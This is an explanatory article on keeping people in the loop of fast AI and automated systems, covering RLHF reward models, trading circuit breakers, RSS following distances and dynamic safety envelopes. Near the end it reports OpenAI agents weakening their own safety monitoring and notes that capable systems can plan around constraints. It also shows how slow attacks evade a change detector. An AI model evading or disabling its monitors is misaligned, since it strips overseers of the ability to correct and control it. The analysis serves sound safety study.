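# Keeping people in the loop of unsafe AI systems: repeated human feedback and limits on behaviour at run time

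## What it means to keep a person in the loop

An automated system is usually said to have a "human in the loop" when a person must judge its actions, or can stop them, while it runs. Companies and regulators use this arrangement when they want a system to be used but nobody can show that it is safe. This is true of much of artificial intelligence (AI). A trained model learns its behaviour from data, and its developers can test it only in the situations they think of, so some of its errors are discovered during use, and the person is there to catch them.

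A person's ability to catch a system's mistakes depends first on how fast the system acts. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, began sending orders to the stock market without tracking which ones it had already filled. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the program sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and that Knight lost more than $460 million. The program was ordinary software, but a system that learns from data can act just as fast.

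In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), hired raters took three to five seconds to compare each pair of short video clips. At that pace, one person approving every Knight order would have needed between 3,300 and 5,600 hours to get through 45 minutes of orders, and no broker could trade that way. With no checker, errors go unseen until the damage shows. Knight did have some warning, because an internal system sent a group of employees 97 automated emails that referred to the program, according to Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error*, but the emails could not stop the orders by themselves.

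The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people may not understand what a machine has done until long after it has finished, and that "the very slowness of our human actions" may make them lose control of it. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) applies this concern to machine learning. A company that slows its system to human pace gives up much of the reason for using AI. If it keeps the speed, nobody can notice when an attacker feeds the system misleading inputs or when circumstances change in a way the system does not detect.

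### What the person can do, and how fast

The dilemma arises when a person's job is to check actions one by one. People can also give judgements that the system learns from, or set limits on what it does, and they have more time for both of those jobs.

A person judging a single action has to do so after the system chooses it and before the system carries it out. Knight's orders went out less than a thousandth of a second apart, too fast for a person to review. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands for its user, is just slow enough for a person to follow. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that one instruction from the user sets off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026),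 the median stretch of work between stops lasted about 45 seconds. The two figures come from different samples, but together they suggest that a user who insists on approving every action would get a request every few seconds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention.

People also seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. Among businesses and developers that build on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic used its own model to do the classification. One explanation it offers is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. In the coding sessions, people still made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but about 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

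A person who supplies judgements for learning does not have to respond before the system acts, because the action being judged is already over. Christiano and colleagues trained agents this way to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Raters watched clips of one or two seconds and judged less than 1% of what the agents did. Each experiment with human raters took between half an hour and five hours of their time. A judgement takes seconds to make but cannot prevent the action that prompted it. It changes the system's behaviour only after the next training update, which may be minutes or weeks later.

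A person can take hours, days or weeks to set limits, which a computer then applies to every action at full speed. Knight needed such limits. City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reports that the regulator found the firm lacked proper controls to block orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds. Someone could have chosen a threshold weeks earlier, without needing to be at a desk on the morning of the mistake. But a limit works only against dangers that someone foresaw, or that happen to push a measured quantity past the limit.

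### Policies and safety envelopes

Researchers call the part of a system that chooses its actions or answers its *policy*. A game-playing agent's policy takes in what is on the screen and chooses a move. A language model's policy takes in the text so far and picks the next word or piece of a word, repeating this until the answer is complete. A *safety envelope* is the set of actions the system may take or states it may enter, and a mechanism separate from the policy enforces it. This separation matters because the envelope can be a short rule that an engineer can read, even though the policy may be an enormous network that nobody fully understands. As long as the mechanism works, the rule holds however badly the policy behaves.

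*Safe AI* (2022) describes a common way to decide what belongs inside the envelope. Some of the situations a system may meet are known to be safe and some are known to be dangerous, but nobody has established whether the rest are safe. The envelope includes only the situations known to be safe. It therefore excludes some harmless behaviour, and engineers try to enlarge it as they learn more. *Safe AI* adds that the envelope needs continual adaptation because operating conditions, hazards and requirements keep changing. A *fixed limit* is a rule that somebody sets in advance and that stays the same during operation. In a *dynamic safety envelope*, which Manheim proposed in 2018, people revise the rule during operation, or help to, at a slower pace than the system acts.

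### Preference labels and reward models

An envelope rules out some actions but doesn't help the system choose well among the rest, so developers often use human preferences to guide that choice. A *preference label* records which of two answers, or two clips in the Atari work, a person thinks is better. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found it much easier to make them consistently.

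People cannot label everything, since an agent may need thousands of hours of play to learn a game. Developers therefore use the labels to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the policy to get high scores from the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. The reward model gives each answer a score, $r$. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then

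$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability $e^2 / (e^2 + e^1)$, which is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of three gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

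In training, developers use the formula to find the scores that make people's recorded choices most probable. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B, so the less probable choice, B, shifts the scores further.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions and notes that real preferences often violate them. The formula assumes that a single number can capture everything people care about in an answer, that preferences don't run in circles (A over B, B over C and C over A), and that it makes no difference who does the labelling. The last is a large assumption. If half of the raters always prefer the short answer and the other half always prefer the long one, the best the model can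 do is score the two equally and give each a 50% chance of being preferred, just as it would if every rater were indifferent.

The labels are also imperfect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats them as judgements that people make under instructions and time pressure, unlike the correct answers in a mathematical dataset. A rater may favour a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident answer that is wrong. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers 73% to 71% in the example above. This assumption does not correct for a bias that all the raters share.

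In *offline preference learning*, developers collect labels once, on answers from an earlier or different model, and train on that fixed set. In *iterated human feedback*, people repeatedly judge the behaviour of the current system as it changes. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tried this at two speeds. In the slow version, they gathered 400 batches of 64 choices, retrained, and had the new model write the answers for the next 400 batches. In the fast version, they updated both the policy and the reward model after every batch. A larger model, trained on real human feedback, made the choices in place of human raters. Shorter rounds help, but retraining from scratch for each one soon takes a lot of computation, so the fast version makes small adjustments instead.

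The reason to repeat human feedback is that a system's behaviour changes during training, so it moves away from the behaviour that people judged. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Pong with labels gathered only at the beginning. Some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had learned from early play, and its scores captured only part of what mattered once the agent played differently. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets later. The labels in this test came from a program that read the game's true score, so they went out of date even though they were accurate.

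### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes human control from human oversight, which laws and company policies often treat as the same thing. Control acts before or during operation to prevent a failure, as when a programmed limit blocks an action or a person must approve it first. Oversight detects failures, corrects them, or governs the system through policy and review. A bank exercises control when it blocks a fraudulent payment, and oversight when it discovers the fraud the next day and reverses the payment. Oversight can prevent a failure only if it can trigger a control. Knight's emails illustrate this, because a message can alert the staff, but someone or something must then be able to stop the orders.

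Under this division, approving single actions and enforcing an envelope both count as control. So does the restraint that RLHF trains into a model, since it takes effect before an answer appears. Reviewing past behaviour and then deciding to tighten the envelope or retrain the model is oversight that leads to a new control. But Manheim and Homewood also describe "active oversight", in which a person watches in real time and intervenes, and they accept that a factory line with a human inspector could count as either control or oversight. They care less about the label than about whether the operator can state which failures the person is meant to handle and how.

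They warn that if someone's job is to approve what a computer has already decided, and the system makes no real use of that person's judgement, the arrangement puts "a veneer of human oversight" on an automated process. Meaningful real-time supervision requires a person who understands the system and its outputs and can step in before the harm occurs. Either condition can fail without the other. Engineers understand a car's fuel injection, but it runs too fast for them to supervise. A reviewer can spend all day on a language model's changes to a large program and may still be unable to tell what the changes will do.

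A supervisor of this kind can also end up taking the blame. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin cites the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Htin objects that the law requires a person to be present without ensuring that the person is able to oversee anything.

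This is only partly fair to the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* also obliges providers to enable overseers to understand a system's limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and override or stop it. It will not be clear for some time whether this gives overseers real capacity. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Under the timetable in European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU safety law already covers.

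## Fixed limits: safe following distance for cars and trading halts in markets

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for people who can override or stop a system, but some systems act too fast for anyone to do so. A car on a motorway covers 30 metres in a second, and a stock market can lose several per cent of its value within minutes of opening. People have turned to fixed limits in both cases. A self-driving car keeps a minimum distance from the car in front, and a stock exchange stops trading when prices fall by a set amount.

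### The following distance

Three researchers at Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology, proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). They argued that road tests cannot show that a self-driving car is safe enough. Human drivers have roughly one fatal accident per million hours, and the public would probably want machines to do a thousand times better. Showing this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and developers would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Smaller tests are weak evidence, because a car that causes one fatal accident per million hours on average still has about a 37% chance of finishing a million test hours without one.

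RSS therefore allows the policy any action inside a safety envelope. The envelope formalises five common-sense rules, which cover hitting someone from behind, cutting in recklessly, right of way, poor visibility and avoidable accidents. The rule against hitting someone from behind is mathematically the simplest.

Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it keeps accelerating until then. It then brakes, perhaps less hard than the front car. The minimum distance is the smallest initial gap that keeps the two cars apart once both have stopped.

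Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most $a_{\text{accel}}$ while it responds and then brakes by at least $a_{\text{rear}}$. The front car brakes by at most $a_{\text{front}}$. During the response time, the rear car travels $v_r\rho$ at its original speed, plus $\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2$ because it is accelerating. Its speed is then $v_r + \rho a_{\text{accel}}$. A car that brakes steadily at rate $a$ from speed $v$ stops after $v^2/2a$, which gives the rear car's braking distance. The front car also moves forward before it stops, by $v_f^2/2a_{\text{front}}$, so this amount comes off the total:

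$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}}\right\}$$

Suppose one car follows another, both at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 15 metres during the response time, plus 0.25 metres from accelerating, and reaches 31 m/s. It needs another 120.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 56.3 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3, or about 79 metres. The two-second rule would give 60 metres.

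Most of the 79 metres is needed because the rear car is assumed to brake less sharply than the front car. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, treats the rear car's figure as comfortable braking and the front car's as an emergency stop. If the rear car also braked at 8 m/s², 19 metres would be enough. If it braked at 4 m/s² but took 1.5 seconds to respond, it would need 127 metres.

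### What the proof covers

Another driver can shrink the gap at any time, so the rule also covers how the rear car must respond. Under RSS, the situation is dangerous as soon as the gap falls below the minimum. During the response time that follows, the rear car may not accelerate at more than $a_{\text{accel}}$. After that it must brake at $a_{\text{rear}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it may not set off while the situation is still dangerous.

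The proof that this works is by induction. A rear-end collision can only follow a dangerous situation. When the situation becomes dangerous, the gap is still just large enough for the required response to prevent a collision. The car therefore ends the episode without a collision, either at a safe distance or at a standstill, and the same reasoning applies to the next episode. With several cars nearby, the rear car calculates the acceleration permitted by each of them and uses the lowest. This takes little computation, and the proof still holds for each pair of cars. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) rebuilt the model in a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and proved that it prevents collisions between cars travelling along a lane.

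These results assume that the front car does not brake harder than $a_{\text{front}}$ or roll backwards, and that the rear car knows the gap and both speeds, responds within $\rho$, and can brake at $a_{\text{rear}}$ or harder. The proof covers planning and assumes that perception is accurate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with perception separately, by having at least two independent subsystems detect every object and testing them on recorded data. This adds the assumption that the subsystems fail independently, though a single cause might make both miss the same object.

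RSS aims for a car that never causes an accident, in a sense modelled on the legal duty to take reasonable care. The proof does not show that the car will never be in a crash, because a car hemmed in on a busy motorway can do nothing if another car swerves into it. Only not driving at all would rule this out. If all road users obeyed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents.

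Somebody still has to choose the numbers, including the maximum braking to assume for the front car, which the rear car cannot measure. With no maximum, every car ahead has to be treated as though it were standing still, and the distance in the example grows from 79 to 135 metres. If the maximum is set too low, the front car may brake harder than the proof allows for, and the proof then no longer guarantees safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to settle the values, because these values determine what every driver may assume about the others.

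### Ice, brakes and an industry standard

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a gap in the formula, whose original proof assumed that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. If the two braking figures in the example are swapped, the formula gives a minimum distance of zero, because the rear car would stop 37 metres short of the front car. But the rear car is still speeding up when the front car begins to slow, so the two collide partway through braking unless the rear car starts at least about 1.9 metres back. Koopman and colleagues corrected this by adding a second calculation for the closest approach during braking.

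Uncertainty about the numbers is harder to fix. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) under different braking conditions. The distance was around 40 metres on a good road, but about 700 metres with the rear car on ice and the front car on a good surface. Drivers would not accept a car that left 700 metres on a dry day, but a car that assumes a dry road loses its safety guarantee when it meets ice. Some events break any reasonable assumption, such as a boulder that stops the car in front instantly or a spilled cargo of slime eels. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded this work and employed Weast, so the criticism came from people who wanted RSS to succeed.

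One proposal is to divide driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry road or steep icy road, each with its own provably safe following distance. The car switches between regions as its estimate of the conditions changes. For example, it might slow down before a bridge in near-freezing weather without having seen any ice. The proof holds within each region, but it remains uncertain whether the car has picked the right one. The limits are still fixed, because engineers set the distance for every region beforehand, although they could add less cautious regions as they gain experience.

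The industry has adopted part of RSS. By 2019 Mobileye's test fleet was using it. Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* reported that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which writes technical standards, would use RSS as the starting point for a standard, IEEE 2846, with Weast in charge. The standard came out in 2022. Its binding part lists assumptions about other road users that developers must consider, but does not impose a single formula. According to IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, the standard leaves out perception errors and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A companion guide describes how to find values for the assumptions, a job that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had hoped regulators would do. IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* announced an amendment to cover more scenarios and road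 users, and listed Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber among the group's voting members.

### Trading halts

Stock exchanges set their limits without a formula. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. The US exchanges responded in 1988 with market-wide circuit breakers, which stop trading in all shares once an index has fallen by a set amount in a day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from trading firms, describes how that amount has changed.

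The first version of the rule halted trading for an hour after a fall of 250 points and for two hours after 400, which were then falls of 12% and 19%. As share prices rose over the following years, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the first trigger to 350 points in 1997, but when the index fell that far on 27 October that year, it had lost only 4.54%. It had fallen by at least that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading stopped for half an hour, and within 24 minutes of reopening, prices had fallen far enough to close the market for the day.

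The exchanges switched to percentage thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30% in 1998. These were too high to halt trading in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes. In 2012 the exchanges adopted the current thresholds, which are falls of 7%, 13% and 20% from the previous close in the S&P 500, a broader index of 500 companies. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m., and each of these halts can occur only once a day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

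A separate mechanism, Limit Up-Limit Down, covers individual stocks. It sets a price band around a recent reference price and prevents trades outside the band. If the price stays at the edge of the band, trading in that stock pauses for a few minutes. The band moves with the reference price, so a stock can still fall a long way if it falls gradually.

On 24 August 2015 these bands triggered many trading pauses. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts and 327 affected exchange-traded products, most of which are funds whose own shares trade on an exchange. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* attributes part of the trouble to another safeguard. Rules meant to prevent a catastrophic sell-off kept nearly half of the shares that the funds held from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. Without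 those prices, the funds' own prices plunged and hit their bands.

The bands could also start in the wrong place. If nobody traded a security in the opening auction, its band was centred on the midpoint of the opening bid and offer, which was often a poor guide to its value. Most halts occurred in such securities, according to an analysis that the SEC cites. The exchanges changed the rule in July 2016. Bad reference prices were not the only cause of the halts, however. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that trading in the funds surged while fewer traders were willing to take the other side.

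### March 2020, and what people do during a pause

The market-wide breaker stopped US trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. Every halt came at the 7% threshold.

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
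| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

A computer compared the index with the threshold every second and sent the messages that halted more than 9,000 securities, so nobody had to decide whether to stop. As each halt approached, staff at the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges, regulators and clearing houses, and kept it open until every security was trading again. CME, the main exchange for stock index futures, did not receive the automatic messages, so its staff stopped trading by hand when they heard the announcement on the call. They were about a minute late, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

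Investors can use the 15 minutes to reconsider. On most exchanges they can enter and cancel orders, which queue for an auction that reopens each stock. According to *Critical Market Crashes*, the traditional reason for a pause is that brokers need time to reach their clients and obtain new instructions or more collateral. CME has since agreed to reopen its index futures five minutes before the stock market, so that traders have a price to go by.

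The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without harming it. Prices swung less from second to second after trading resumed, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. This is fair evidence that the halt mechanism worked, but weaker evidence that the halts calmed the market, because nobody can observe the same mornings without a halt and the exchanges were assessing their own rule.

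### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. The index fell through both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year. The next morning the securities regulator defended the rule as a cooling-off period and said the market would adjust to it. Its statement appeared in Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016).

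On 7 January the index reached the 5% threshold at 9:42 a.m. Trading resumed at 9:57 and stopped for the day at 9:58, after less than 15 minutes of trading in total. Both halts came slightly late, when the index had already fallen 5.38% and 7.21%. Tang Weijie (唐, 2016) attributed the delay to the time the exchanges needed to calculate the index, transmit it and shut down trading.

The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Its spokesman said the breaker had not been the main cause of the slump, but its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Analysts told Fortune that the thresholds were too low and too close together. The SEC's staff had also criticised the American thresholds of 1997 as too low. The two American halts that year came at falls of about 4.5% and 7%, close to the levels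 China chose.

### The magnet effect

Many traders blamed China's trouble on a *magnet effect*, in which prices move faster towards a halt because it is near. An investor who needs to sell today and sees the index approaching the threshold will sell now rather than risk being locked in. If enough investors do this, they trigger the halt.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled a market with and without a circuit breaker. A halt forces investors to keep shares they might want to sell when news arrives, so they value those shares less as a halt becomes more likely. In the model, prices swing more sharply near the threshold, and the chance of a halt rises faster and faster. In S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020, they found more volatility, more trading and a greater tendency towards sharp falls as prices neared the threshold. These data fit the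 model, but markets tend to be volatile after a large fall even when no breaker is near.

In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues compared second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures while the circuit breaker was in force with prices from a period without one, when the index moved far enough to have triggered it. Near the threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, but only while the breaker was in force. Further falls did not become more likely, and ordinary volatility did not rise. Demand for immediate trades rose, but the supply of offers did not. The breaker lasted only four trading days, so the sample is small, but the study provides the most direct evidence of a magnet effect.

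The American evidence from March 2020 suggests the opposite. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group noted that on 11 March the index fell to 6.07% below its previous close without reaching 7%, and on 16 March it fell to 12.18% below without reaching 13%. These two near misses count against a strong magnet effect. The halts themselves are less informative, because three came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight had already pushed futures to their own limit. One of these, on 16 March, came after a single second of trading, which left traders little time to rush to trade before the halt.

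Limits on single stocks can also attract prices, because some investors exploit the limit rather than trying to trade before it is reached. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017), in *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect*, found that large investors in China pushed shares up to the daily maximum and sold them at a profit the next day.

Together, these studies suggest that a magnet effect occurs when thresholds are tight for the market, but that it is unproven for wide thresholds. Hui Chen, who co-wrote *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, draws a similar practical lesson in an interview with Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Chen says a threshold should reflect how much prices normally move, so China's more volatile market needed a wider threshold than the US market, not a narrower one.

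### A model and a round number

Manheim treats RSS as a provable limit and the circuit breaker as a rule of thumb that gives a much weaker assurance. RSS derives the following distance from the physics of braking, so an engineer can calculate how much longer it must be on a wet road and, after a collision, ask which assumption failed. The circuit breaker's 7% threshold doesn't come from an equation. The MWCB Working Group accepts that nobody can set the thresholds with "surgical precision", and defends the present ones by pointing to 30 years of experience.

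A trading halt has the advantage that nobody needs to know why prices are falling. The same threshold applies whether the cause is a pandemic, a war or a faulty trading program. But RSS protects only against situations that somebody has described in equations, and only if the numbers in them match actual driving conditions.

Another difference is that traders know where the threshold is and can act on it, whereas the driver in front does not brake harder because the car behind keeps a particular distance. A proof about a trading halt would therefore need a model of how traders respond to the halt itself. Hui Chen advises regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading rather than rely on price alone. In March 2020 there were no obvious signs, and Chen thinks the market would probably have coped without the halts. Looking for such signs would reintroduce some of the judgement that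 a fixed limit avoids.

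## The dynamic safety envelope: limits that people revise slowly

A fixed limit, such as one on a car's following distance or on a fall in share prices, is reliable only while the conditions assumed when setting it hold. Manheim proposed the dynamic safety envelope for systems that operate in changing surroundings and that nobody understands well enough to describe in equations.

The policy acts at full speed inside the envelope while a monitor compares what is happening now with what usually happens. When the monitor detects a change, it alerts people and may also pause the system until they have looked. They find out what has changed, with the help of other software if needed, and decide whether to keep, tighten or loosen the limits. The system then runs within those limits until the next alarm. People can take a day to decide because they are judging one change in the surroundings, not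 the thousands of actions the system takes.

Manheim reached this design by elimination. Developers cannot always build a system that needs no supervision, because in some cases nobody can rule out adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model go wrong. Copies of human minds running on fast computers could supervise in real time, but they are science fiction. The dynamic envelope has no proof of safety, unlike a car's following distance, but it can be less restrictive than a rule of thumb such as a trading halt, which has to suit all conditions. Manheim calls it a "stop-gap measure" that could make systems marginally safer.

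### Why the envelope is separate from the policy

A developer could instead train one model to be both useful and safe, but training can strike a bad balance between the two aims. Suppose a model earns 10 points for banning a propaganda account and loses 5 for banning an honest one. A ban raises the model's expected score whenever the chance that the account spreads propaganda is above one in three, so the model may learn to ban accounts that are probably honest. A separate rule, such as a maximum number of bans per hour, is not part of this trade-off.

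Separation also makes slow revision practical. To change a trained model's behaviour, developers have to retrain and retest it. A reviewer can change a maximum in a few minutes and knows exactly what the change does. If bad data corrupts the policy, the maximum stays the same. This protection is weaker if the envelope is partly learned from the same data, and Manheim allows for learned envelopes.

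Once the two parts are separate, different organisations can run them. A company that earns money from a fast system has a reason to set loose limits on it. Manheim suggests that an industry consortium or a government regulator could hold the envelope. The regulator would not need to understand or even see the policy, because the envelope applies to what the system does, but it would need staff who can respond to an alarm. Everyone involved would also have to agree on how cautious the limits should be, and Manheim accepts that such joint decisions have drawbacks.

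### A system that bans propaganda accounts

Manheim illustrates the idea with a system that detects automated propaganda and bans the accounts that spread it. Because the system keeps learning from live data, an attacker can manipulate it by running bots that post obvious propaganda in messages designed to resemble those of some honest users. The system correctly bans the bots, but it also learns to treat the shared features as signs of propaganda and begins to ban the honest users too. Someone who checked the bots' bans one by one would find each ban correct.

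A change detector may still notice that something is different. One of the simplest is the cumulative sum, which adds up small departures from normal until they amount to something. Suppose the system normally bans 100 accounts an hour. Every hour, the detector takes the number of bans, $x_t$, and subtracts the baseline of 100 and an allowance of 10 for ordinary variation. It adds the result to a running total, $S_t$, which starts at zero and never falls below it:

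$$S_t = \max\{0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 100 - 10\}$$

The alarm goes off when the total rises above 60. If the attack pushes bans up to 130 an hour, each hour adds 20.

| Hour of the attack | Bans | Running total | Extra bans so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 130 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 130 | 60 | 90 |
| 4 | 130 | 80 (alarm) | 120 |

The total only equals 60 in the third hour, so the alarm goes off in the fourth. This delay is a drawback of ignoring brief surges. A single hour with 160 bans would add 50 to the total without setting off the alarm, and five normal hours would bring it back to zero.

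By the time of the alarm, the system has banned 520 accounts, 120 more than usual. If all the extra bans fell on honest users, some of them have been shut out for almost four hours. The system may also have retrained itself on four hours of the attacker's data. The alarm doesn't undo any of this, but it can trigger a response that somebody chose in advance. Manheim mentions stopping the system until a person has reviewed the change, or leaving the suspicious data out of training until then.

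The reviewer first has to find out whether the rise is an attack or a real wave of propaganda. Manheim suggests comparing it with other data sources, since a similar shift elsewhere would point to a wider change. If the wave is real, the reviewer can raise the baseline to 130 and let the system carry on. If the rise is an attack, the reviewer can restore the 120 accounts, delete the tainted data and tighten the envelope, perhaps by requiring a person's approval before the system bans any account more than a year old.

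### Slow attacks and late alarms

An attacker who raises the ban rate slightly can do more damage than one who raises it sharply. If bans rise only to 112 an hour, the running total grows by 2 an hour, and the alarm sounds in the 31st hour, after 372 extra bans. If they rise to 110, the total stays at zero and the alarm never sounds, although the system bans 1,680 extra accounts a week. Reviewers could lower the alarm threshold from 60 to 30, which would catch the original attack in its second hour, but they would get more false alarms and have less time for each alarm.

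Updating the baseline also gives attackers an opening. Suppose the reviewer resets it every week to the previous week's average, to keep up with legitimate growth. An attacker who adds 10 bans an hour each week never sets off the alarm, and after ten weeks the system is banning 200 accounts an hour. An attacker might also keep the count unchanged by getting 30 honest users banned in place of 30 bots. Monitoring other quantities, such as the number of appeals, would help detect this, but only if somebody thinks of them beforehand.

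Harm can also come before the review, however good the detector is. A network can restore a banned account, but recovering stolen money is much harder. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's models, warns that an action may already be complete when the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent does not undo it. It also tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions, because the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. A slowly revised envelope is therefore best suited to small, reversible actions. If a single action could do lasting damage, the envelope has to exclude it from the start or require approval first.

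Somebody also has to know what safe behaviour is. The detector can establish that bans have risen to 130 an hour, but not that 130 is too many. Even when people can explain what they want in plain language, it is hard to turn the explanation into a rule that a computer can enforce. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of agents built on language models and concluded that this step is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations of plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That is a narrow test, and people may do better than the models, but a mistranslated rule is dangerous because the computer will enforce it exactly as written.

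Manheim's proposal is for machine learning systems in narrow domains, such as the ban system, which has no representation of the detector that monitors it. Manheim concedes that the approach does not extend to systems with general intelligence at or above the human level, because a system that is aware of its constraints can plan around them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, but said this might be "benign" over-persistence (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

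### Who revises the limits on language-model agents

In 2018 Manheim knew of no existing system of this kind. Since then, developers have had a strong reason to build enforced limits, which they usually call guardrails, because agents now send emails, run code and move money. Guardrail projects differ a good deal in how much they rely on people to revise the limits.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing such limits. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. If he is not, the system asks the user before the money is sent. A rule can also stop the task, carry out a predefined action or make the model reconsider. The checks take milliseconds.

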